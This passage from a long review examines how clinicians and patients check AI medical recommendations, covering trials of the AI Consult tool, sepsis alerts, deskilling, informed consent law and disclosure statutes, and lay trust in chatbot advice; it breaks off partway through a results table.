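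This comparison depends on how the reviewers decided whether an officer had adopted the AI's output. They compared the notes from before the AI's comments with the final notes, and attributed a change to the AI if it matched the AI's output and departed from what the officer had first written. They did not watch the consultations or ask the officers what they were thinking, so an officer who had already decided on a change but hadn't typed it yet would count as having followed the AI. Most records also had only one reviewer, and one of the reviewers accounted for 10 of the 37 major concerns.

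A later audit of the major concerns found that most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing an unsuitable test or treatment that the officer had already chosen. An officer can "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, but she has to change her plan to adopt good advice. Inertia may therefore explain some of the gap between 58% and 22%. Even so, the officers failed to stop more than half of the harmful recommendations, although in some of those cases the original error was theirs.

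### Red alerts and patient outcomes

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the second version in a randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as an inappropriate prescription.

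Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers didn't. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Neither result shows a clear effect. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. The results probably differ in direction because the two groups' patients were spread unevenly across the clinics.

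A panel of family doctors rated the notes from 2,000 consultations, and officers with the tool were more likely to have recorded an appropriate treatment plan (odds ratio 1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). Officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the gain may reflect better notes rather than better treatment. The trial found no significant difference in the use of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in how many patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure started treatment.

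The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought 71.6% of these decisions were unjustified.

Officers who followed the advice fully made at most 195 of the 716 unjustified decisions, so at least 521 came from officers who followed only part of it or none. Since so little of the advice was unsafe, the main failure must have been rejecting good advice, the opposite of automation bias. This is also the more harmful mistake when an AI is wrong only about 4% of the time, as the sign-off formula shows. The panel may have been too harsh in places because it judged from written records, and an officer might have had an unrecorded reason, such as a patient who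 couldn't pay for a test.

### Why the AI Consult studies seem to disagree

An earlier study of the same tool reported much better results. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the second version to about half of its officers, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits with and without it. Independent doctors, who didn't know which officers had the tool, rated a sample of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, officers with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%) and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. OpenAI funded the study, chose the raters and took part in the analysis.

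The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest, since both found better plans on paper and neither found a clear benefit to patients. In the earlier study, 3.8% of the patients whose officers had the tool said in a follow-up call that they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Better notes may not lead to measurably better health because most of the errors don't show up in patients within two weeks. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that the raters found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. In the trial, treatment failed for only about 2% of patients. Many people who visit a primary care clinic have an infection that will clear up anyway, and an unnecessary antibiotic or a missing follow-up plan won't make them return to the clinic. Because failures were so rare,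 the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a halving of the failure rate. Its results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

The officers were also encouraged differently. In the first month of the 2025 study, they had training but no coaching, and treatment errors fell by 4%, which was not statistically significant. Penda found that, at the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved whether or not the officer could see the warnings, so showing them had changed very little.

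Penda then made the software faster, appointed a respected colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, and told each officer how her rate of unresolved warnings compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The trial added no such incentives, so its officers may have had less reason to act on the warnings.

Another possible reason is that some officers in the comparison group may have already learned from AI Consult. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in mostly the same clinics, so some of them had probably just spent weeks using it. Any learning would have made the two groups more alike than the design intended.

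Coaching officers to resolve red warnings can push them to accept mistaken ones, because their colleagues will hear about any they leave unresolved. The warnings were informative here, since the raters found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment warning and 34% of those that ended with a green tick. But a green tick did not rule out errors, so an officer who takes it as clearance will make errors of omission.

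### Confirming a sepsis alert

Two other deployments recorded what clinicians did with each recommendation. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) scans hospital records for signs of sepsis. When it raises an alert, a doctor or other senior clinician is supposed to open the case and confirm or dismiss the suspicion. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2022) reported in *Factors driving provider adoption of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system* that clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

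Many of the patients didn't have sepsis, so a 38% confirmation rate isn't a sign of poor review. In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*, Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) therefore studied only patients who did. They followed 6,877 patients at five hospitals, all of whom had an alert before anyone had started antibiotics. After adjustment, in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did.

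Prompt confirmation may save lives, since the patients with confirmed alerts also got antibiotics sooner. But confirmation was not randomized, and clinicians can confirm an obvious case quickly, while a patient with several illnesses at once is harder to diagnose and more likely to die. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but records are an imperfect measure of that. Some of the researchers had also developed the system.

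The study shows why rejections are worth examining. Every patient in the comparison had sepsis, so every alert that a clinician dismissed or left unanswered was correct.

### Choosing a radiotherapy plan

McIntosh and colleagues (2021) found that doctors judge AI treatment plans differently when a real patient will receive them. In *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative-intent radiation treatment of patients with prostate cancer*, doctors compared two radiotherapy plans for each patient, one made by an AI and one by a human planner, without knowing which was which. The first 50 cases were a simulation using past patients. For the next 50, the patient received whichever plan the doctor chose.

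The doctors found the AI's plan acceptable about as often in real cases (86%) as in simulated ones (92%), but they preferred it less often in real cases (61%, compared with 83%).

The drop may have occurred because doctors looked harder, or became more cautious about anything unusual in a plan, once a patient was going to be treated with it. It may also reflect the different patients in the two phases. A dislike of AI can't easily explain it, because the doctors didn't know which plan was the AI's. Whatever the reason, experiments in which clinicians accepted half or more of an AI's wrong recommendations on paper may not predict how they review plans for real patients. Real stakes may make reviewers more selective, but McIntosh's study doesn't show that they get better at spotting errors, since most of the AI's plans were good and rejecting one didn't necessarily protect the patient.

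### Too little time to review

Clinicians often blame poor review on lack of time. Rosbach and colleagues tested this in *Stuck on Suggestions* by asking pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, the experts had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

The time limit didn't change how often the experts abandoned a right answer for a wrong one after seeing the AI's figure, which happened in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. An answer counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing. But the mistakes were larger under time pressure, off by an average of 28 percentage points with the limit and 19 without it. Across the whole experiment, the experts also moved further towards the AI's figure when they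 were rushed.

With only 19 cases on each side, the experiment could easily have missed a difference in frequency. A countdown is also a poor substitute for the pressure of a busy day, which comes from the number of cases still waiting and leaves a doctor free to choose which ones to hurry.

The AI still helped experts working under the time limit. Their average error over all images fell from 15.3 points without the AI to 12.2 with it, lower than the 13.6 they averaged alone with unlimited time. But a hospital that looked only at this average might not notice that, at the 25% threshold, the AI led experts to change 38 right answers to wrong ones and to correct only 29 wrong ones.

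The best-known figure on review speed concerns insurance payments, not treatment. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published in 2023 by the news organisation ProPublica, described PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that flags claims when a test or procedure doesn't match the diagnoses Cigna will pay for. A company doctor then signs the denials, often in batches. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022 Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

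At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take about 100 hours of doctors' time. A doctor could reach that average without looking at each claim, by spending one minute on a batch of 50 similar claims and signing them all together. She may have checked that the rule suits that kind of claim, but she can't have checked whether any of the 50 patients was an exception, and checking for exceptions is the main reason for having a doctor sign.

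Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI, that it speeds up payment for common, inexpensive tests, and that nobody is refused care because the review comes after treatment. The timing does mean that the review can't block treatment, but a patient can still be left with the bill. Patients sued in federal court in California in 2023, and in March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. Several states have since passed laws on insurers' use of algorithms.

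### Loss of skill

A clinician can only catch an AI's mistakes if she could do the task reasonably well herself, and she may get worse at it if the AI usually does it for her. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors there then used the AI for some examinations and not for others.

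The researchers looked only at examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) in the three months after. The adjusted analysis also pointed to a decline.

If the AI caused the whole drop, experienced doctors lost about a fifth of their detection rate within months, which is surprisingly fast. But the study compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could have contributed. The centres were performing many more colonoscopies in the second period, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer growths. It is also unclear whether the doctors had lost an ability or had just got used to waiting for the AI to highlight something, a habit that might disappear after a few weeks without it.

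AI Consult may have had the opposite effect. Over the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, but stayed between 45% and 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues think the officers learned to avoid common mistakes before the AI flagged them. The officers may have learned only what triggers a red response, and nobody tested them with the tool switched off.

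A plausible reason for the difference is that Penda's officers had to commit to a diagnosis and a plan before the AI commented, so they kept practising and got feedback on their own work. The colonoscopy AI marked growths while the doctor was still looking for them. Doctors who sign treatment plans already written by software get even less practice, but no comparable study has measured the effect on their prescribing.

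## What informed consent requires patients to be told about AI

Patients can give informed consent only if they are told what matters to the decision. Lawyers and ethicists disagree about whether this includes the fact that software recommended the treatment.

Suppose a 76-year-old man has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause clots and strokes. He takes apixaban, a blood thinner, which lowers his risk of a stroke but makes him bleed more easily. He falls twice in a month, and his clinic's AI recommends stopping the apixaban. His doctor looks at the recommendation for 20 seconds, agrees, and tells him to stop taking it.

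### What makes consent valid

Valid consent has four conditions. The patient must have the *capacity* to decide, which means being able to understand the options, weigh them and give an answer. The choice must be *voluntary*, made without pressure or deception. The doctor must *disclose* the relevant facts, and the patient must *understand* them. Patients often don't understand what they are told, but the dispute about AI is mostly about disclosure.

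According to Cohen's *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2020), American courts began to hold doctors liable for telling patients too little only in the early 1960s. The states now divide about evenly between two tests. Under the physician-based test, which the Kansas Supreme Court set out in *Natanson v. Kline* (1960), a doctor must tell the patient what a reasonable doctor would in similar circumstances. Under the patient-based test, the doctor must disclose anything *material*, meaning anything a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably find significant when deciding. The leading case is *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), about a young man whose doctor did not tell him before back pain surgery that it could paralyse him.

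Most courts that apply the patient-based test focus on the diagnosis, the proposed treatment, the alternatives, the risks and benefits of each, and what is likely to happen if the patient does nothing. So the man should hear that stopping apixaban makes a stroke more likely and that he could keep taking it.

To win an informed consent claim, a patient must show that the doctor failed to disclose a particular risk, that the risk then occurred, and that he or a prudent person would have decided differently if they had known about it. If the man has a stroke, he can easily point to an undisclosed risk of stroke, but it would be much harder to show that he would have kept taking apixaban if he had known about the software. Some states also apply the duty to disclose only to surgery and other invasive procedures. In those states he may have no informed consent claim over a pill, though he could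 still sue for negligent advice.

### The treatment, the software and the data

"Consent for medical AI" can mean three things, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making*. The man might consent to stopping apixaban, to his doctor's use of AI in reaching that advice, or to the processing of his health data. He could reasonably agree to one but not another, for example to stopping the drug but not to his clinic sending his notes to an outside company.

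US privacy law generally lets a clinic use a patient's record for treatment without separate permission, so clinics rarely give American patients a choice about how their data is used. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from British bowel surgeons, proposes recording separate consent for treatment, for data use and sharing, and for involvement in developing AI tools.

### Why American law seldom requires disclosure

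Cohen concludes that a doctor who doesn't mention AI usually hasn't violated informed consent law, mainly because AI advice is one input among many. A doctor deciding on a treatment may draw on a half-remembered lecture, a journal article and the last 30 patients she saw, and the law doesn't require her to list them. A duty to mention AI is even less likely under the physician-based test, since few doctors seem to mention the software they consult in the background.

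He also looks for precedents that might support disclosure. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), New Jersey's highest court let a patient sue after his chosen urologist's colleagues operated on him instead. A patient might also complain that software made the decision instead of his doctor. But patients have a stronger expectation that a particular person will operate on them than that one person will do all the thinking. In *Moore v. Regents* (1990), California's highest court required doctors to disclose research or financial interests that could affect their judgement. This precedent is more relevant to an AI that a hospital bought to cut costs than to one meant to improve care.

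Cohen therefore thinks a claim is more plausible in a few situations:

- The patient asks whether the doctor used AI, and the doctor falsely denies it.
- The AI is opaque, so nobody can explain its advice.
- The AI plays an outsized role in the decision.
- The hospital uses the AI to save money and not to improve care.
- The doctor lacks good grounds to trust the AI's output.

Cohen imagines a doctor who chooses a drug by consulting a Magic 8-Ball, a fortune-telling toy. Any reasonable patient would want to know that. He compares opaque AI to aspirin instead, though it may look similar to the toy. Doctors can recommend aspirin without knowing how it works, provided they have good reason to believe that it does. A regulator's approval could supply that reason for AI.

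The law has changed little since. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there was little case law and no duty to disclose in most cases. As an ethical standard, she favours "proportionate transparency", in which doctors should explain more when AI has more influence on the decision.

One weakness of the comparison with lectures and articles is that an AI recommends a treatment for a particular patient, which a journal article doesn't do. In several of the experiments described earlier, clinicians accepted half or more of an AI's wrong recommendations, which suggests they don't treat its advice as just one input among many. Cohen accepts that the analogy with a substitute surgeon gets stronger the more automatically a doctor adopts the advice. But then the duty to disclose depends on how carefully the doctor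 checked the advice, which the patient can't see and a doctor with automation bias may misjudge.

### What patients say they want to know

The patient-based test makes patients' opinions relevant, and most say they want to know when AI is used in their care. In *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Jodyn Platt and colleagues asked 2,021 US adults how true it was that "It is important that I am notified" about AI in their health care. Of the respondents, 62.7% answered "very true," and only 4.8% did not find notification important.

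The answer options probably contributed to such a lopsided result, since three of the four ("somewhat", "fairly" and "very" true) expressed some agreement (Psychiatric News, 2024). The survey also dates from June and July 2023, and opinions may have changed since.

Patients care more about being told of some uses of AI than others. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 participants rated it important or very important to hear about every use of AI in their care. In focus groups, though, some said they didn't need to know about AI that schedules appointments.

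How the doctor uses the AI matters too. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 524 US adults said which way of making a complex diagnosis they trusted most. Most (62.8%) chose a doctor working without AI, and 26.7% chose a doctor who decides first and then consults AI. Only 7.8% chose an AI that goes first with a doctor checking it. The man's clinic used this last method to decide about his apixaban.

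None of this proves that AI use is material in the legal sense, because a patient may want to know about the software and still take the same tablet. None of the three surveys ran the more direct test Cohen suggests, in which researchers give people the same recommendation with and without a mention of AI and see whether the mention makes fewer people accept it.

Telling patients that AI drafted a message to them doesn't seem to upset them much, though doctors may worry that it will. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, satisfaction stayed high when patients learned about the AI. Of the disclosure statements tested, patients preferred the shortest: "This message was written by Dr T. with the support of automated tools."

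That sentence doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence", and it says that the doctor wrote the message. But Chen and colleagues found that doctors' edited replies can stay close to the AI's draft, so a patient who reads the short statement could easily think the doctor did most of the writing when the AI did.

### Deciding which tools to mention

Telling patients about every tool that affects their treatment isn't practical. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) notes that doctors don't usually mention automatic electrocardiogram readers or other long-established decision support, even though these affect treatment. But it also cites a survey in which 60% of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI.

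Mello and her colleagues propose deciding tool by tool whether to tell patients about AI. Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* summarises their two criteria as the risk that the tool will cause physical harm and how far the patient can act on the information. They argue that disclosing every tool could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. Even when doctors don't need to mention a tool at the bedside, hospitals should be open about their use of AI and involve patients in overseeing it. The framework is for tools with human oversight, so it applies directly to recommendations that a doctor signs off.

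The second criterion creates a loophole because a hospital partly controls how much its patients can do with the information. If it offers no alternative to the AI, it can argue that disclosure would be pointless. The loophole is perhaps small, since outside an emergency a patient can nearly always ask the doctor to look again, decline the treatment or go elsewhere.

Under a rival framework, consent also depends on how independently the tool acts. Rose, who co-wrote it, told the journalist Kusterbeck that patients should give formal consent if an AI makes decisions separately from humans. The framework also recommends formal consent if the AI's suggestion would significantly change the care plan, and it takes clinical risk into account. If the patient's care doesn't change, the doctor may not need to mention the AI.

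Doctors and patient advocates tend to disagree about what patients should be told about AI. In focus groups for *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates wanted patients to be notified at the point of care, while doctors feared that this would add paperwork and overwhelm patients. One bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for the type of suture they use.

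### The case against a general duty

Hatherley (2024) argues in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that doctors have no general moral duty to disclose AI that only supports their decisions. Cohen reaches a similar conclusion about the law.

One argument for disclosure is that an AI system may fail in a new hospital or work worse for some groups of patients. Hatherley replies that an unreliable system should have a very narrow role or none. Warning the patient doesn't make the system safer, and it shifts responsibility away from the hospital, the developer and the regulator.

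That is right about bad systems, but a tool can be good enough to use and still carry risk. Doctors have to warn patients that apixaban can cause bleeding, even though it passed its trials. Hatherley can answer that unaided doctors also make mistakes and don't have to disclose their error rates. He makes the same point about bias, calling it a double standard to demand disclosure of an algorithm's bias but not the doctor's.

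*Race in the Machine* draws the opposite conclusion from bias. It argues that it is unjust to manage the health of people of colour with a technology that probably encodes centuries of unequal care without telling them. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, note that correcting the racial bias in one widely used American algorithm would have raised the share of Black patients in a programme of extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. Patients have an obvious interest in knowing about a fault that large. But researchers had to study the algorithm to find it, and Cohen doubts that an ordinary doctor could have known about it or explained it to a patient.

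Hatherley also denies that patients' preferences can settle what is material. In a homophobic society, many patients might refuse treatment from a gay doctor, but this wouldn't oblige doctors to disclose their sexuality. He thinks distrust of AI is often irrational too, because people avoid even algorithms that do better than humans.

The comparison shows that a survey alone can't create a duty to disclose, but it doesn't show that distrust of AI is a prejudice. A patient with a complex illness would have had good reason to be wary of the sepsis AI that Sivaraman and colleagues tested, because it had a poor record in complex cases.

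The hardest argument for Hatherley to answer is that an AI may not weigh outcomes against one another as the patient would. He gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which favoured treatments that prolong life over those that preserve its quality. Similarly, an AI's recommendation to stop apixaban implies a judgment about how many strokes are worth risking to prevent a serious bleed, and a man who watched his wife live for years after a disabling stroke might judge differently.

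Hatherley replies that textbooks contain value judgements too, and that patients are safe as long as the doctor knows which values are in the software and discusses the options properly. This seems reasonable if the doctor is attentive, but after a 20-second look, a doctor probably doesn't know how the software weighed strokes against bleeds.

He ends by warning that disclosure could protect hospitals more than patients, because a hospital that harms someone with a poor system could say that the patient knew about it. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, share this concern but still see a place for consent. They argue that a hospital must first show that a tool is safe, effective and fair, and that a patient's consent can't make up for missing evidence. Patients should then get a say over uses that involve a real choice, such as talking to a chatbot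 before a therapy appointment, but they don't need one over systems built into the hospital, such as a sepsis alert that neither patient nor clinician can normally switch off.

### Refusing AI, or asking for a second opinion

Some ethicists want patients to have more than a right to be told about AI. Holm (2024) lists a right to know that AI was involved, and how, along with rights to contest its output, get a second opinion and receive "human only" care. In earlier work, Ploug and Holm defended the right to refuse AI partly on political grounds, arguing that patients may reasonably fear its effects on society and should be able to act on those fears.

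Hatherley objects that the same argument would give patients a right to opt out of managed care, in which insurers limit treatment to control costs. Patients have reasonable fears about managed care too, but they have no such right. A right to refuse AI would also be expensive to honour once X-ray machines and electrocardiographs contain it, since hospitals would have to keep a second set of equipment.

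Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, offer a workable middle position, in which the strength of a patient's claim depends on what he is trying to protect. His claim is strong if he doesn't want an outside company to have his records, or if he belongs to a group on which nobody has tested the model. It is weaker if he wants the hospital to run a parallel service without AI, because other patients would bear some of the cost. They advise doctors to find out what the patient objects to, say which uses of AI they can avoid, explain any drawbacks of avoiding them, and record the agreement.

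By 2023, Ploug and Holm themselves saw limits to refusal. A patient who refuses AI avoids its errors but also loses its benefits, and fewer patients will accept that loss as AI improves. They therefore argued for a right to an independent second opinion, which the health system should mostly provide.

Ploug and Holm think another AI could give the second opinion, sparing doctors the extra work, as long as it is substantially independent of the first. Asking the same model again would be useless, because a fixed model given the same data will make the same mistake. They also argue that patients should have a right to choose a fully automated decision when it is likely to be better than one with a human involved.

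Independence is hard to achieve. In the lisinopril example, a second AI from a different company would read the same out-of-date medication list, but a human could ask the patient about it.

### Disclosure duties in statutes

Legislators have started to require what the courts have not. The American laws differ in what triggers the duty, so a patient's right to know depends on where he lives:

- **California.** Assembly Bill 3030 took effect on January 1, 2025. Clinics that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information must say so and explain how to reach a human. The duty doesn't apply if a licensed clinician has read and reviewed the message.
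- **Texas.** Senate Bill 1188, in effect since September 1, 2025, requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis, which includes recommending a course of treatment from the patient's record. House Bill 149 added a broader duty on January 1, 2026. Providers must disclose AI used in a health service or treatment by the day it begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.
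- **Utah.** A law in effect since May 1, 2024 required licensed professionals to disclose when a person is interacting with generative AI. In May 2025 the state narrowed this to high-risk interactions, which can include medical advice.
- **Illinois.** A law of August 2025 covers therapy. A therapist who records or transcribes sessions and uses AI to help with the work needs the client's written consent.

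California's exemption is based on the assumption that a clinician's review makes disclosure unnecessary. Doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed errors in AI drafts, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to record a review, however quick it was.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a clinic to tell patients what it does with their data and why. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing", and where such decisions are allowed, patients can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 22 usually doesn't apply if a doctor signs off on the recommendation, although regulators say in their guidance that a token sign-off isn't enough.

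Newer rules require disclosure even when a human makes the decision. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* reports that since August 2, 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system. That covers chatbots but not software that only the doctor sees. Italy's Law 132 of 2025 goes further and requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care.

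### What the man on apixaban should hear

In Texas or Italy, the doctor would have to tell the patient about the AI. California's law wouldn't require this, because the doctor spoke to him in person and no AI wrote to him.

| Position | What the doctor should say about the AI |
|---|---|
| Cohen, on US case law | Probably nothing, unless the man asks. The 20-second look strengthens the case for disclosure, because the AI may have played an outsized role. |
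| Mello and colleagues | Probably that AI was involved. A stroke or a bleed is serious harm, and the man can ask for a proper review. |
| Hatherley | Nothing. The doctor's fault was deciding too quickly. |
| Spector-Bagdady and London | Nothing can excuse the tool if it is unproven. If it is sound and optional, the man should have a say in its use. |
| Ploug and Holm | What data the AI used, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how it and the doctor divided the work. He should also have access to an independent second opinion. |

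How the doctor and the software divided the work is probably the most useful of these facts to the man, and the most uncomfortable for the doctor to disclose. The doctor could satisfy many disclosure rules by saying "We use AI to support our decisions", but the man would learn much more from hearing "The software suggested this and I've only glanced at it". He would probably then ask the doctor to look again.

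Whatever anyone thinks of AI, ordinary consent already requires the doctor to explain the risks of a stroke and a bleed, and the alternatives to stopping. She can't do this well if she hasn't compared them herself. If she reads out the software's reasons instead, the man may hear an accurate list of risks but wrongly believe that his doctor has weighed them for him.

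## What a patient's approval can and cannot catch

Patients can catch errors, as some did in the kidney disease trial by Samal and colleagues. One patient spotted losartan on a visit summary and could recognize the error from knowing they had never taken it, without needing to know what the drug does.

### What patients are placed to notice

A patient has the best chance of noticing an error that conflicts with something she has experienced or wants. Some examples:

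- **Medical history.** Software recommends propranolol for a woman's migraines. The drug can set off an asthma attack, and she has asthma that her new clinic never recorded.
- **Allergies.** A man remembers coming out in hives after taking amoxicillin as a student, but his record lists no allergies.
- **Current medicines.** A man on apixaban takes ibuprofen from the supermarket for his knee. The two together make bleeding more likely, and no prescription record shows the ibuprofen.
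- **Past side effects.** The woman in the lisinopril example knows that amlodipine made her ankles swell.
- **Preferences.** A bus driver turns down an allergy tablet that would make him drowsy.

Patients may know the crucial fact and not mention it. The woman may see no connection between asthma and a migraine tablet, and the man may not realise that Augmentin contains amoxicillin. The *Policy Memorandum* (2026) from Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy lists facts that patients may not volunteer when they renew a prescription, such as new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, or a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking a common type of antidepressant.

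Direct questions about the patient's history help a great deal. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a study of 80 new outpatients in which the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. If the doctor asks only "Are you happy with that?", the patient has to guess which parts of her history are relevant.

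Patients can seldom judge a dose. People who take methotrexate for arthritis take it once a week, and taking it daily can be fatal. Someone who has taken it weekly for years would probably question a daily prescription, but someone starting it would have no reason to. The choice of drug is just as hard to judge. A woman with a urine infection can't tell that the bacteria in her area often resist her antibiotic. Patients also don't know everything about their own bodies. Failing kidneys, for example, may cause no symptoms until long after a blood test would show the problem.

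### What patients understand and remember

Patients need to understand a plan before they can check it. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021), a review of studies of patients' comprehension, found that patients had a limited understanding of even the basic parts of consent.

Patients tend to remember their diagnosis better than the possible complications of treatment. *Effect of informed consent on patients undergoing gastrointestinal surgery* reports that 94.2% of 414 patients fully recalled their diagnosis and 81.6% the operation, but only 55.6% the possible complications. Patients over 50 recalled less than younger ones. A patient may have understood the complications when she agreed and forgotten them later, so poor recall doesn't prove that she chose badly. But forgetting them will make it harder for her to recognise a complication at home.

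Research volunteers have similar gaps in understanding. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies and found that 75.8% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time and 74.7% understood the nature of the study.

Asking patients whether they understand is a poor test. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1% of patients said they understood the consent form, but for each part of it, 9.8% to 16.4% gave an account that didn't match what they had signed, usually by leaving out something they had agreed to. Results also depend on how difficult the material is. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, a Romanian study, people averaged 6.81 out of 8 on questions about a standardized scenario.

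Consent forms are often too hard to read. *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms* (Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues, 2026) describes research forms as legalistic and written at an 11th-grade level, while the usual recommendation is 6th grade. Language models can simplify them. According to *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis*, more than 80% of people who read GPT-4's summaries of cancer trial forms said they understood the trial better. But GPT-4 also wrongly added details that weren't in the original form. In *Quality of Conventional versus Artificial Intelligence Oral Surgery Consent Forms*, AI-written forms were easier to read than conventional ones but still harder than recommended.

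Most of this research measures how readable a form is or what readers think of it. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* found 33 studies, 21 of them cross-sectional. Randomized trials are only starting to appear. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned randomized trials in which patients receive plain-language versions of their medical documents before seeing the doctor.

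A clear form can still describe the wrong treatment. It helps patients catch errors only if it includes the facts behind the recommendation. A patient who reads "You need a second tablet because your blood pressure is still high on amlodipine" can reply that she stopped taking amlodipine in April. "This tablet lowers your blood pressure" is easier to read, but it doesn't show her that the recommendation assumes she still takes amlodipine.

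### How well people judge an AI's advice

Many patients now consult an AI before they see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay readers can tell good answers from bad. They took patients' questions and doctors' replies from an online health forum, then had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four doctors assessed the AI's answers, and an answer counted as low-accuracy if most of them doubted it. About 300 people took part in three experiments.

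In the first experiment, participants correctly identified whether a doctor or an AI had written an answer only about half the time. In the second, 96 participants rated the trustworthiness of answers on a five-point scale without knowing the source. They gave accurate AI answers 4.26, low-accuracy AI answers 4.06 and doctors' answers 3.85. The difference between the last two ratings was not statistically significant, so participants trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers.

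The comparison is somewhat biased toward the AI because the doctors' replies were quick forum posts, some of them garbled, and participants found them harder to understand. GPT-3 is also very old, though a newer model's rare mistakes may be just as convincing.

People also often abandon their own view when an AI disagrees. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, asked 81 lay people to choose among three diagnoses for short written cases, listen to a scripted recommendation from a supposed AI, and choose again. They changed their answer in 45.7% of the trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no difference. The study didn't score any diagnosis as correct, so it can't show whether people were right to switch. Agreement from the AI also made participants more confident, which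 is dangerous when a patient and an AI make the same mistake.

### The study by Bean and colleagues

The largest of these experiments tested what happens when people use an LLM to decide what care they need. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each of them one or two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants had to name the possible conditions and choose among five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

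The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. They collected 600 responses from each group.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
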